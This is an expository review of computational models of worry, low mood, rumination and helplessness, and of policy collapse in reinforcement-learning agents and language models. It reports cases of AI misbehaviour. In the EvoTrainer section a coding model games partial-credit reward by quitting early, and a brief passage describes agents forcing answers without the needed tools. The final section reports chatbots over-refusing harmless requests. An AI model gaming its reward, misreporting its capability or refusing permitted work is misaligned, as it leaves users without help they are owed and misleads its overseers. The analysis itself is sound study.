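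A person may trust their own choices and still fear bad luck. Gagne and Dayan (2022), in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry*, model this fear with *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. Instead of averaging over all possible outcomes, it averages over the worst fraction, α:

CVaR(α) = the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes

Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of winning 5 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. With α = 1, the agent values it at its ordinary average, a gain of 2.5. With α = 0.2, the agent averages only the worst fifth of outcomes, half of which are losses of 20 and half wins of 5, so it values the gamble at −7.5 and refuses it. In the fork example, a low α would change nothing, because no outcome there depends on luck.

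Over several steps, the agent's valuation depends on when it applies α. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* distinguishes an agent that commits to one level of risk at the start from one that applies the same level again at every step. Suppose each of two days brings a 10% chance of losing 10 points in an accident, so the average total is −2. With α = 0.1, the agent that commits at the start values the two days at −11. The agent that reapplies α each day values them at −20, as though accidents on both days were certain, although the chance of that is 1%.

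Gagne and Dayan (2020), in *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning*, describe worry as the planning that suits someone with an exaggerated aversion to risk. "Offline" planning means simulating possible events between actions and revising plans. When α is low, meaning that risk aversion is strong, rare disasters largely determine what each option is worth, so thinking about them is the most useful planning the agent can do. On this account, chronic worry results from α being set too low. Sharp Lab's *worry as planning* instead suggests that worriers have poor control over when they plan, so they think about bad outcomes when doing so only harms them.

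The human evidence so far concerns attitudes to risk more than worry. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), Gagne and Dayan reanalysed people's choices in a standard two-step decision task and found substantial risk aversion, which people's tendency to repeat earlier choices had concealed. Risk aversion is also hard to distinguish from pessimism. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* modelled how cautiously mice explored, but could not determine from the data whether a mouse expected danger to be likely or gave extra weight to unlikely danger.

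A standard artificial agent learns average rewards, which corresponds to an α of 1. Some agents learn the whole range of possible rewards, which lets a designer set α lower. The replay used in training some agents resembles offline planning, and Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that replaying too many bad possibilities may correspond to worry or rumination. An agent that replays its most surprising experiences most often might return repeatedly to a rare disaster. But each replay would normally make the disaster less surprising, so the agent would replay it less often.

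### Low mood as a record of disappointment

*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that mood tracks recent prediction errors. It cites a gambling experiment in which people's happiness depended on whether results were better than expected, not on total winnings. The result held among 18,420 smartphone players. Mood, in turn, changes how good the next reward seems.

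Eldar and Niv had earlier expressed this feedback in equations:

δ = f^m × r − Q

h ← h + η_h(δ − h)

m = tanh(h)

The agent keeps a running average, h, of its prediction errors, and η_h sets how quickly this average changes. The function tanh converts h into a mood, m, between −1 and 1. When f is above 1, it sets how strongly mood affects the perceived size of rewards. In a neutral mood, f^m equals 1, so the agent perceives rewards at their actual size. The agent still updates its expectation Q by ηδ, as an ordinary learner does.

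This feedback can speed up learning. Suppose an animal expects 1 unit of fruit from each tree, and warm weather has raised every tree's yield to 2. Let η be 0.1, η_h 0.5 and f 1.5. The first tree produces a prediction error of 1, which raises the animal's expectation for that tree to 1.10 and its mood from 0 to 0.46. At the second tree, 2 units now seem like 2.41, so the expectation there rises to 1.14. At the third, 2 units seem like 2.70, and the expectation rises to 1.17. Without mood to carry over what the animal learned at earlier trees, each expectation would have risen only to 1.10.

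The same feedback can also cause a downward spiral. Suppose the animal already expects 2 units, keeps receiving 2, and starts with a mood of −0.2 because of an unrelated loss. After six more rewards, its mood recovers to −0.03 if f = 1.5, but sinks to −0.55 if f = 3, and the next 2 units then seem like 1.09. Mood sinks in the second case because, with a reward of 2 and f above about 1.65, a small drop in mood causes a disappointment larger than the drop itself.

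Even this spiral does not last, because the animal's expectation falls as well. The disappointments shrink, and its mood begins to recover with the seventh reward. By the twelfth, its expectation is down to about 1.47, and the reward seems better than expected. Eldar and colleagues relate such swings to bipolar disorder. They suggest that persistent low mood may arise when a person learns too slowly from bad surprises. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives half the time, and an agent learns four times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones. Its expectation settles around 0.8, but the average reward is 0.5, so rewards keep falling short of its expectation by 0.3 on average.

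Behaviour can also keep a low state going. Huys, Daw and Dayan (2015), in *Depression*, argue that many symptoms of depression are probably useful in hard circumstances and become a disorder when they enter a self-reinforcing spiral. Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan (2016), in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, simulated a rat in one such spiral. After one warning signal, the rat's best action prevented a shock only 20% of the time. The frequent shocks made the signal more frightening, and fear made the rat freeze. Freezing never prevented a shock, so the fear grew. In the mood model, an animal that stopped visiting trees would similarly miss the rewards that could restore its mood.

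Eldar and colleagues cite an experiment on how mood affects learning. People played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among those who described their emotions as unstable, winners later preferred the second set of machines and losers preferred the first. Both groups favoured the machines they had played in a better mood.

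Evidence from patients fits the spiral less well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, asked people to rate their happiness every two or three rounds of a gambling game. They modelled each rating as a baseline plus the effects of recent rewards, expectations and prediction errors, giving the latest the most weight. They also used questionnaires to separate symptoms specific to depression or anxiety from those common to both. Among 116 patients with depression, anxiety disorders or bipolar disorder, prediction errors affected mood less in those with higher depression-specific scores (a correlation of −0.216). The same was true of 1,026 people outside the patient group. In this larger group, prediction errors affected mood slightly more in people with higher anxiety-specific scores, but the patients showed no such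 link.

The correlation is the opposite of what we would expect if depression were an active spiral fuelled by strong reactions to disappointment. But Wang and colleagues measured how surprises affect mood, not how mood affects the perception of rewards, which is the part of the spiral that f controls. They also tested each patient only once, and a spiral might already have ended in the blunted state they observed. The correlation is small, accounting for about 5% of the variation between patients.

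An ordinary artificial agent computes prediction errors but has no mood variable that changes how it values later rewards. Some language models are trained by comparing each attempt at a task with the average of the model's attempts. When the other attempts fail, the average falls and a success counts for more, whereas a low mood would make it count for less. Unless a designer adds a mood variable, a general pessimism would have to arise some other way, for example through weights that many tasks share.

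### Rumination as an unanswered question

People usually worry about the future and ruminate about the past. In *Modelling Rumination as a State-Inference Process*, Bedder, Pisupati and Niv (2023) treat rumination as an attempt to work out what kind of situation one is in. Someone whose boss has shouted at them might search their memory for similar incidents. If they conclude that everyone is irritable on Mondays, they could start working from home on Mondays.

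The model agent is in one of two possible situations, X1 or X2, and B is the probability it gives to X2. It can take the action that suits X1, take the action that suits X2, or recall another memory. Each memory, o, changes its belief to

B′ = P(o|X2)B / [P(o|X1)(1 − B) + P(o|X2)B]

and recalling one more memory is worth

Q(recall, B) = c + Σ P(B′|B)V(B′)

Here c is the negative reward for recalling, and V(B′) is the value of the best choice after the belief changes to B′. The agent stops recalling when acting has a higher value than recalling.

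In the simulations, each memory is a number from 1 to 100. Memories average 45 in situation X1 and 55 in situation X2, but they vary so much that any one of them is weak evidence. A memory of 55 raises the agent's belief in X2 only from 0.50 to 0.53. X2 was always the true situation, so acting on it earned 100 points, and the loss the agent feared from acting on it by mistake could never happen. When the agent thought a mistake would lose it 25 points, it acted once its belief in X2 reached 0.69, after an average of 6.64 memories. When it thought a mistake would lose it 400 points, it kept searching until its belief reached 0.94, after an average of 20.77 memories.

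A pessimistic starting belief also lengthened the search for the right action. But when recall was heavily penalized and the feared loss was large, the agent skipped the search and immediately took the action that seemed safer. The search also grew longer when memories varied more than the agent expected, rising from an average of about 26 memories to 42 in one set of simulations. If memories varied far more than expected, the agent might never become certain enough to act.

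Only that last case is a rumination-like loop. In the simulations where the agent correctly modeled how its memories varied, each memory added some evidence, so the agent deliberated for a long time but kept making progress. Bedder and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions likely to produce long searches, and that no data exist on how real ruminative episodes start, continue and end.

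*Rethinking Rumination*, by Payton, Vitello and Austerweil, instead explores whether optimal inference could produce excessive searching without any negative bias. *Depression as inferential rigidity* describes rumination as a failure to stop drawing conclusions from a fixed premise, such as "I am incompetent", that the person cannot question. If an experiment supplied a clear answer, the first account suggests that a person would stop searching once they accepted it, whereas the second suggests that they would keep reasoning from the premise.

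*Gone fishin’… for distinct patterns of belief-updating in late-life worry and rumination*, a study of older adults, gives the inference account some support. People who ruminated more took in new evidence more slowly, while those who worried more relied less on information given at the start. In Bedder and colleagues' model, an agent that gave each memory half its proper weight would need about twice as many memories to reach the same certainty. But the study measured how people interpreted evidence in a game, not how long they searched their memories, and neither worry nor rumination predicted overall performance.

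Prolonged thinking can also interfere with later learning. In *Rumination Derails Reinforcement Learning with Possible Implications for Ineffective Behavior* (2022), experimenters induced rumination in 49 people, who then did worse on a learning task. Narrowed attention did not explain the effect.

Most simulated agents cannot ruminate in this sense, because they must act at every step and have no option to recall a memory first. The training program schedules their replay, so the agents do not control when it ends. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering comes closer to ruminating, since it can continue or stop. But unless it can look something up or run a test, each further sentence draws only on its training, the prompt and what it has already written.

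## Can repeated failure make a trial-and-error agent stop trying?

Most of the models of anxiety and low mood change some part of the learner, such as its trust in later choices or its sensitivity to reward. An unaltered learner might also stop trying if it failed often enough, and might not start again even when trying would work. In machine learning, *policy collapse* means that an agent settles on inaction, or on one repeated behaviour, although something better is available.

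### How soon a value learner tries again

In the broken-button example, the agent's estimate of the value of trying settles at −0.2 after a long run of failures, so it does nothing except when it explores. Once the button works again, three tries raise the estimate to −0.10, then −0.01, then 0.071, and the agent goes back to trying.

The wait for those three tries depends on how often the agent explores, since only half of its random choices are tries:

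| Share of turns spent exploring | Average turns per try | Average turns until trying looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 60 |
| 1% | 200 | 600 |
| 0% | No tries | Never |

At 1% exploration, the agent misses almost all of the 480 points it could have earned in those 600 turns. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 lengthens the wait to 23 tries, or about 4,600 turns.

An agent that has failed a million times recovers about as fast as one that has failed a hundred times, because the estimate cannot fall below −0.2.

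Recovery is harder when a task takes more steps. If the reward comes only after five tries in a row, and the agent has come to prefer doing nothing at each step, an agent with 10% exploration would complete the sequence about once in 3.2 million attempts, so it is effectively stuck even though it never stops exploring.

### When trying itself becomes rare

Some agents store no values and adjust the probability of each action directly, by a *policy-gradient* method. Language models usually learn from rewards in this way. For a choice between trying and doing nothing, the agent needs only one adjustable number, θ, which sets the probability of trying:

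π = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

The average change in θ on each turn is

Δθ = η × π(1 − π) × (r_try − r_nothing)

where η is the learning rate and the last bracket is the difference between the two rewards. The factor π is there because the agent learns about trying only on turns when it tries. At even odds, π(1 − π) is 0.25. For an agent that tries once in a thousand turns, it is about 0.001, so the same reward produces about 1/250 of the update.

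With a learning rate of 0.1 and a net reward of 0.8, an agent that tries once in ten turns takes about 170 turns to return to a 50% chance of trying. An agent that tries once in a thousand turns takes about 13,000 turns. Its first success raises its probability of trying only from 0.00100 to 0.00108, and it needs about a hundred successes to recover, compared with three for the value learner.

This agent also becomes less likely to try the longer it fails. If each try loses 0.2, the probability of trying takes about 50,000 turns to fall from one half to one in a thousand, and then it keeps falling. Recovery takes roughly a quarter as long as the failure lasted, because each success gains four times what each failure lost.

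Actions can also become rare without any failure. As a language model learns which words earn reward, it gives the alternatives less probability. Researchers track this with *entropy*, which is higher when a model spreads probability more evenly across its choices. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at training step 30. Such declines come mainly from words in answers that scored above average, according to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), so success narrows exploration more than failure does.

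*Long-MDR* (2026) points out that a small narrowing of an agent's choices at each step can have a large effect over a long task. For example, if a plan needs three unusual choices and the probability of each falls from 10% to 5%, the plan becomes one-eighth as likely. But a model should become more certain as it learns, so *Long-MDR* counts falling entropy as a collapse only when rewards have also stopped rising.

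### A trap in a grid world

Shahid (2026), in *The Agency Circuit*, compares policy collapse to learned helplessness and tries to produce such a collapse. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a 20-by-20 grid. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, bumping into a wall loses 1, and an ordinary move loses 0.01. The grid has a 5-by-5 trap in the middle where, according to the text, every move loses 0.1. An episode ends at the goal or after 500 moves.

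Shahid trained two standard agents. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Its exploration fell from 100% of moves to 10% over the first 100,000 steps. The other was the same agent with a curiosity bonus, which it received when it failed to predict what would happen next. Shahid expected the bonus not to help, because an agent soon learns to predict a trap that always punishes it.

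Over ten runs, both agents had a success rate near 0%. Once in the trap, they stayed there for nearly the whole episode, and Shahid's example paths show them moving in loops.

Another DQN agent had a monitor, loosely modelled on the brain circuit that controls passivity in rats. The monitor used the last 50 moves to compute a helplessness score, h, between 0 and 1, which predicted how much the agent was about to lose. It also kept a control score, c, which jumped towards 1 when the monitor intervened and otherwise shrank by 0.5% per move. If h(1 − c) exceeded 0.8 while the agent was in the trap, the monitor replaced the agent's move with a random one. The monitored agent learned to leave the trap quickly and reached the goal at a high rate.

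Shahid's explanation is that a forced move restores the agent's belief that its actions have effects. The published settings make this doubtful. In Shahid's example episode, an intervention pushes h(1 − c) nearly to zero, which means c is close to 1. The monitor can't act again until c falls below 0.2, which takes about 320 moves. The monitor could therefore force at most two moves in an episode, while 10% exploration already produces about 50 random ones. The forced moves are the same four moves the agent can make anyway, so it is unclear why one or two more would help.

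The monitor also has an unfair advantage, because its program includes the trap's location. The size of the trap penalty is also uncertain, because the text gives it as −0.1 but a figure of the grid gives it as −2.0.

More seriously, Shahid did not train an identical agent on the same grid without the trap. That agent might have failed too, since a single distant goal is hard to find. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show that past punishment caused the failure.

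The agents' behaviour does not look much like a learned belief in futility. They had no option to do nothing, so "inaction" here means looping, and unlike the yoked dogs, they could have left the trap at any time. With Shahid's discount factor of 0.99, staying in the trap forever is worth −10, while wandering outside it is worth about −1. An agent that had learned these values would leave the trap even if it had never found the goal. The standard agents seem to have learned too little about the grid, rather than learned that nothing works.

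Shahid also tested the trained agents, without further learning, in two new traps. In the first, moves failed 90% of the time, and in the second, any move sent the agent back to the start. The monitored agent succeeded in both, and the standard agents never did. But forcing a move can't help an agent escape the second trap, because a forced move also sends it back to the start. The monitored agent probably succeeded there by taking a route that avoided the trap.

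### When every attempt fails

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used way to train language models, compares attempts at the same task with one another, much as Schulz's training did. The model makes G attempts, and each attempt i receives an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable. If every attempt fails and earns 0, every advantage is also 0. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) *VH-GPO* (2026) calls such a set of attempts an "all-failure, zero-signal group".

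If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for hard tasks, the chance that a group of attempts provides a lesson is roughly the number of attempts (G) times the model's success rate (p). With eight attempts, 99% of groups provide a lesson when the model solves the task half the time, but only 8% do when it solves the task 1% of the time. Groups in which every attempt succeeds also provide no lesson, but *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats groups in which every attempt fails as the more important case, because the model has no success to learn from.

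Tasks on which a model fails every attempt are common. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 models on two collections of mathematics problems. Before reward training, the models failed every attempt on 42% to 83% of the problems, depending on the model and the collection. After one pass through the training data, the range was still 39% to 78%.

A group of equal failures does not change the model's probability of trying, so the model has not learned to give up. The value learner, by contrast, lowered its estimate after every failed try. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a term in the training objective still pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself. On hard problems, this could undo what the model had learned elsewhere, but it would not teach the model to be passive.

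*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models performed worse when they failed every attempt on a larger share of problems, with a correlation of −0.86. This does not show that failing to learn from those problems caused the worse performance, since weaker models fail more often anyway.

A developer can restore the learning signal by arranging for at least one attempt to succeed, for example by giving hints or starting with easier tasks. In *VH-GPO*, a stronger model takes over where the learner failed, then hands the task back at the earliest point from which the learner can finish it. This is a little like dragging the helpless dogs over the barrier, except that the learner has no belief that trying is futile.

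### When effort is the only difference

The situation changes if attempts also lose points for length or effort. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a problem, one of 1,000 words and one of 1,010, and loses 0.0001 points per word. If both fail, their rewards are −0.100 and −0.101. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. The 10-word difference therefore trains the model to write less as strongly as a much larger difference would, and a penalty a hundred times larger would give the same advantages. If one attempt had solved the problem and earned 1 point, the model would have learned to repeat that one, even if it was longer.

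Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, prove this result for groups of two and argue that it makes models cut their reasoning short. They trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps and gave a bonus for short correct answers in every run. In three runs they also applied a length term to wrong answers, and all three collapsed. With the weakest version of that term, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and the average answer shrank from 5,553 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 901.

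However, the runs do not isolate the effect of failure. Two runs had no length term on wrong answers, and one kept an accuracy of 84.4% while the other fell to 59.6%. The proof also assumes a penalty on long wrong answers, but the formula Lee and colleagues print for the training runs penalises short ones. Even if the results hold, they show a model that still answers every time, though its answers are too short to work out the problem.

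A clearer case of stopping comes from *EvoTrainer* (2026), which trained a small language model to fix bugs in software. Its reward included partial credit for incomplete fixes. In one version, the training program multiplied this reward by

1 − 0.3 × (turns used / maximum turns)

so using every turn reduced the reward by 30%. A comparison version had the same partial credit but no deduction.

| Training step | Turns per attempt, with deduction | Bugs fixed, with deduction | Turns per attempt, without | Bugs fixed, without |
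|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5 | 24.7% | 36.8 | 23.5% |
| 50 | 6.2 | 19.2% | 41.2 | 27.1% |
| 100 | 4.2 | 17.7% | 44.3 | 26.9% |
| 150 | 1.2 | 0.5% | 44.2 | 29.5% |

The model earned more reward by stopping because it received partial credit. As the share of fixed bugs fell to almost nothing, the average partial-credit score rose from 0.83 to 0.91, probably because untouched code still passes most of its tests. If the limit was 100 turns, a perfect fix that took 37 turns would have earned 0.89, slightly less than an attempt that did almost nothing. The problem was therefore the reward, since the model had found a better way to earn it. Prasad's agents similarly stopped stepping forward when every step carried a penalty.

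The collapse could still make recovery difficult. By step 150, rewards were nearly identical within 94% of groups, so the model had few successes to learn from. In another version with the deduction and a coarser score, the model went from 36.7 turns to one by step 150 and was still taking one turn at step 250. *EvoTrainer* reports no run in which the developers removed the deduction after a collapse. Such a run would show whether the model stays passive once the deduction is gone.

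A penalty subtracted for each turn applies even when an attempt fails, so a quick failure scores better than a slow one. A penalty that multiplies the reward doesn't change a reward of zero, and neither does discounting. *ProCredit* (2026) calls discounting a "length tax" because each extra turn before a reward multiplies its value by another factor of γ. In its experiments, discounting made agents take fewer turns and lowered their success on medium and hard tasks, but barely lowered it on easy ones.

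To discourage agents from giving up, *Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives 0 to an attempt that runs out of turns but −1 to one that ends in a malformed command or a cut-off response. Without this difference, a length penalty could make an attempt that broke off after two turns score better than one that kept working and failed after a hundred. The main training run had no length penalty, so it did not test whether this rule prevents giving up.

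A hard length limit can have a related effect. In *DLER* (2025), all 16 attempts scored zero on about half of the training problems early on, mostly because the answers were too long. The model then learned mainly from problems it could already solve briefly, and its answers became shorter than the limit required. When the training program replaced problems that gave no signal, the model later lengthened its answers again to use the available space.

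### Stopping without a clear cause

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that stopped acting during training. The agent averaged 18.9 turns per attempt over the first five of 29 recorded steps and 0.96 over the last five. Its success on separate test tasks fell from 23% to about 1%.

The agent's text per turn had more than tripled, but in a typical late attempt it wrote out the commands it should have run and never ran them. This looks more like losing the ability to use its tools than giving up. Its entropy also rose, from 0.134 to 0.230, so its choices had not narrowed.

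By the end, the agent was failing nearly every group of attempts, and the pull towards its earlier version dominated the updates. But batches with no partly solved task appeared mainly in the last three steps, after the agent had stopped using tools, so they were more likely a result of the collapse than its original cause. Du and colleagues could not rule out a growing mismatch between the probabilities recorded during the attempts and those the training program computed. They report only this one collapsed run.

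When their training succeeded, agents became more persistent. In one such run, turns with tool use rose from 69.9 to 106.7 per test task, and the share of attempts that made no edit fell from 1.6% to 0.8%. The share of attempts in which the agent used up its budget by repeating itself rose from 1.6% to 5.4%.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that when the tools needed for a task were missing, reward-trained agents recognised the problem but often forced an answer anyway. The paper attributes this to training in which every task had a solution, so the agents learned always to produce an answer. Rewarding agents for completing tasks can therefore make them persist when they should stop, which is the opposite of helplessness.

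### Depression-like behaviour without failure

An agent can also show depression-like behavior without an unusual history of failure. In *Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning*, Chalmers, Duarte and colleagues (2024) weakened the connections in an agent's network using *weight decay*, which continually shrinks each connection in proportion to its strength. This simulated the loss of dendritic spines (the small outgrowths through which brain cells connect) in people with depression.

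Ordinary and weakened agents learned under the same reward rules in the same small room, which contained a required goal, several optional rewards and a hazard. Over 20 repetitions, ordinary agents collected almost two optional rewards per episode, and weakened agents about one. The weakened agents valued distant rewards less, although both kinds had the same programmed discount factor. They also gave a low value to moving forward when the hazard was still some steps away, whereas ordinary agents did so only when it was directly ahead.

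Yet the weakened agents had not stopped trying. They reached the required goal in every episode, and in a room containing only that goal they did slightly better than the ordinary agents. Chalmers and colleagues suggest that the weakened network had enough capacity for a simple strategy but not a richer one. The decay also reduced the network's plasticity, meaning that after the early part of training its connections changed less in response to each prediction error.

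The condition was reversible. When the experimenters applied the decay to an ordinary agent, it fell back on the simpler strategy. When they removed the decay, the agent's rewards dropped further, then returned to their old level as it relearned the room. A small amount of decay improved performance, which is why engineers often use it in ordinary training. An agent may therefore ignore optional rewards because of a badly chosen training setting rather than past failure.

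Chalmers and colleagues also tried changing how the agent learned from rewards. They looked for four signs: loss of interest in optional rewards, spreading avoidance, steeper discounting and more exploration. The weakened network showed all four. Neither faster learning from bad outcomes nor weaker prediction errors produced any of them. For simpler choices, changes to learning can be enough. Dunsky (2026), in *Simulating Depression with Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced depressed people's choices by changing how strongly a learner responded to prediction errors or regret, without giving it a history of failure.

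## Can punishment make an agent too cautious?

Repeated failure can stop an agent from trying at all. Punishment can instead make an agent avoid just one option while it keeps acting in other ways. This is sensible while the option is bad, but an agent that avoids the option cannot find out whether it has improved or whether it was bad in the first place.

### Why avoidance preserves itself

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. An agent keeps choosing an option it overrates, so the results correct the mistake, but it avoids an option it underrates and so gets no results that could correct that mistake.

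Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives +3 or −2 with equal chance. The risky option is better on average, with a mean reward of 0.5. An agent tries the risky option once, keeps a running average of its rewards, and continues choosing it unless that average falls below 0. Half of such agents get −2 on the first try and switch to the safe option. Because they no longer sample the risky option, their average for it stays at −2 and they never return to it.

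The agents that draw +3 continue, but they can still make the same mistake later. For example, two losses right after the first win would lower the average to about −0.33. With unlimited turns, roughly another quarter of all the agents leave the better option this way, so three in four end up with the worse one.

Now suppose the risky option pays +2 or −3, so it is the worse choice. Half the agents win on their first try, overrate the option and keep choosing it. Eventually each of these agents' averages drops below 0, and the agent stops choosing the option. The agents average their results correctly in both cases, but only the error of being too cautious can last.

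The agent with the broken button had out-of-date information. Here the world has not changed, and the agent was merely unlucky.

Occasional exploration weakens the effect but doesn't remove it at once. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner that still samples an option with a low estimated payoff, but less often. The learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more; otherwise, it draws one more. Its final estimate is −0.141 on average, and 58.7% of learners finish below 0. On average, ten more draws reduce a first average of +1 to about 0.17, while one more draw raises a first average of −1 only to about −0.67.

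The bias fades with more draws. It is also milder in a learner that uses Bayes' rule, which accounts for sample size. Denrell proves that such learners are right on average, but that when payoffs follow a bell curve, most of them still underestimate the option, while a minority overestimate it by larger amounts.

Denrell and March point out that slower learning offers some protection, but it also makes an agent slower to abandon a bad option. Suppose an agent starts with an estimate of 1 for the risky option and moves it a tenth of the way towards each result. It would take four losses in a row at the start to drive this agent away. But if the option always gave −2, the agent would also choose it four times before giving it up, while the agent with the running average would choose it only once.

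### Seven disorders in a grid world

Most modern agents learn from many episodes at once, so one unlucky result affects them less. Prasad's grid-world agents, for example, trained in eight copies of their world for 600,000 steps. Prasad changed the reward to make them avoid things.

In *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed had already produced behaviour resembling anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder in this way. Prasad says they labelled the behaviour after seeing it and reported single runs. For the 2026 study, Prasad covered seven disorders and fixed the measure of each in advance. Each disorder was produced by changing one term of the reward or, for impulsivity, the discount factor. Prasad repeated most settings with ten random seeds (different random starting points) and did 1,375 runs in all.

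For anxiety, the agent received this reward at each step:

r′ = r − w × (threats in view / all threats)

Here r is the ordinary reward, and w is the dose, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.3. For post-traumatic stress, the agent received a shock of 0.05 to 0.4 points on one tile of the short route to its goal, which it could avoid by taking a long detour. For depression, the agent lost between 0.01 and 0.1 points for each step forward.

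| Change to the reward | Measure | No penalty | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for threats in view | Choice of the valuable, risky goal | 73% | 43% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Shock on the short route | Average distance from the shock tile | 2.20 | 2.99 | 3.22 | 3.88 | 5.76 |
| Penalty per step forward | Share of actions that were steps forward | 81% | 73% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

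The anxious agents still finished the task, but they went to the goal worth 15% as much as the other. Prasad also switched on the penalty for a healthy agent that had already been trained in the room. After another 150,000 training steps, it was almost as avoidant as agents punished from the start.

Prasad compared the anxious agents with four controls. The first was the ordinary agent in the table's "No penalty" column, and the second had a bonus for novelty and always chose the risky goal. The third and fourth had extra inputs to the part of the network that estimates value. The third received random numbers and chose the risky goal 60% of the time. The fourth received the same information about threats and goals as the anxious agents and chose the risky goal 53% of the time. It is the fairest comparison, because it differs from the anxious agents only in having no penalty. Compared with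 this agent, the higher doses had a clear effect, but the lowest dose did not, since its figure of 43% has a margin of error of 18 points.

The depression agents changed abruptly. At a penalty of 0.02 per step they moved almost normally, and at 0.05 they stood still. A direct route across their nine-by-nine grid takes at most 16 steps forward, which would lose them 0.8 points at the higher penalty. If the goal was worth 1 point, the walk would still have paid. But an agent that has not yet found the goal wanders about and pays for every step, so it may learn to stand still before it learns that there is anything to reach. (Prasad's rule of analysing only runs that solved the task cannot have applied to these agents, because an agent that never steps forward never reaches a goal.)

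Agents can freeze without any such penalty. In a room with moving obstacles, Prasad's ordinary agents, trained with common default settings, turned on the spot until time ran out. A higher learning rate and a stronger incentive to explore helped, but these agents still reached the goal only 30% of the time.

Prasad repeated part of the experiment in a three-dimensional world, where a standard agent saw only images. The penalty on movement again reduced steps forward, from 73% of actions to 5% at the middle penalty and none at the highest. The anxiety result did not carry over, because agents with no penalty already took the safe route in every episode and adding one could not make them more avoidant. Prasad reasonably blames the design of the room, but this leaves the anxiety result supported by only one purpose-built grid. Since agents can avoid a threat completely without extra punishment,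 avoidance alone is not evidence of an unusual training history.

### Caution or obedience?

Prasad raises and largely accepts the objection that an agent should avoid a threat if it loses points for approaching it. On this view, the results at increasing doses show only that the agents followed their altered reward, and Prasad treats them as a check that each penalty works as intended. Similarly, the coding agent that lost reward for every turn was right to stop early.

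The objection is clearly right at the highest setting of the anxiety penalty, w = 0.3. An agent that spends three steps with every threat in view loses 0.9 points. If the risky goal is worth 1 point, that leaves 0.1, so a safe goal worth 0.15 is the better choice.

The altered reward makes it harder to explain the agents' caution at the second dose, where w was 0.03. Even 20 steps with every threat in view would lose only 0.6 points, less than the 0.85-point difference between the two goals, yet these agents chose the risky goal only 20% of the time. The lava can't have deterred trained agents much, since ordinary agents always reached one goal or the other. If the goals had these values, the agents were more cautious than even their altered reward warranted.

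Early experience in training may explain this. Control agents that had the threat information but no penalty also passed up the better goal almost half the time. An agent that fell into the lava early, or happened to find the safe goal first, would have had little reason to return to the corridor, and a small penalty could have led more agents to avoid it. This would be the hot stove effect, but confirming it would require a record of what each agent encountered early in training.

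Prasad also tested whether any penalty of the same size would make agents avoidant. One version shuffled the threat readings across time, so the agent lost as many points as before but at times unrelated to any threat. Two other versions used random readings or tied the penalty to a different measure. Agents always avoided the risky route under the true penalty, but under the altered penalties they avoided it at most 20% of the time and stayed about half as far from the threats. So punishment in general doesn't make these agents avoidant. But the test doesn't answer the objection about obedience, because an obedient agent would also ignore a penalty unrelated to where it went.

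Prasad answers the objection by pointing to what happened after the punishment ended. The anxious agents mostly kept avoiding the corridor, whereas the checking agents stopped checking. An agent that simply followed its current reward would have returned to the better goal. This is good evidence that avoidance can outlast its cause, and the asymmetry Denrell and March described explains why.

The reply does not work for at least one of the results that Prasad counts as unplanned, which is that agents with "mania" behaved like the opposite of anxious agents. Prasad penalised the manic agents for having threats out of view, the reverse of the anxiety penalty, so obeying the penalty would be enough to explain the contrast.

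### Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

*Over-refusal* is when a chatbot declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured it in 21 open-weight models. On harmless requests that look risky, refusal rates ranged from 0.26% for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 40.70% for Airavata-7B. Llama-3-8B, which refused 11.12%, declined to help someone create a website for debate about free speech. It also refused to respond to a user who had said only that they were proud to be Jewish.

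Among the 21 models, those that refused harmless requests more often were not safer. The rate of over-refusal had almost no correlation with the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests (−0.03). Airavata-7B, which refused harmless requests most often, still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones.

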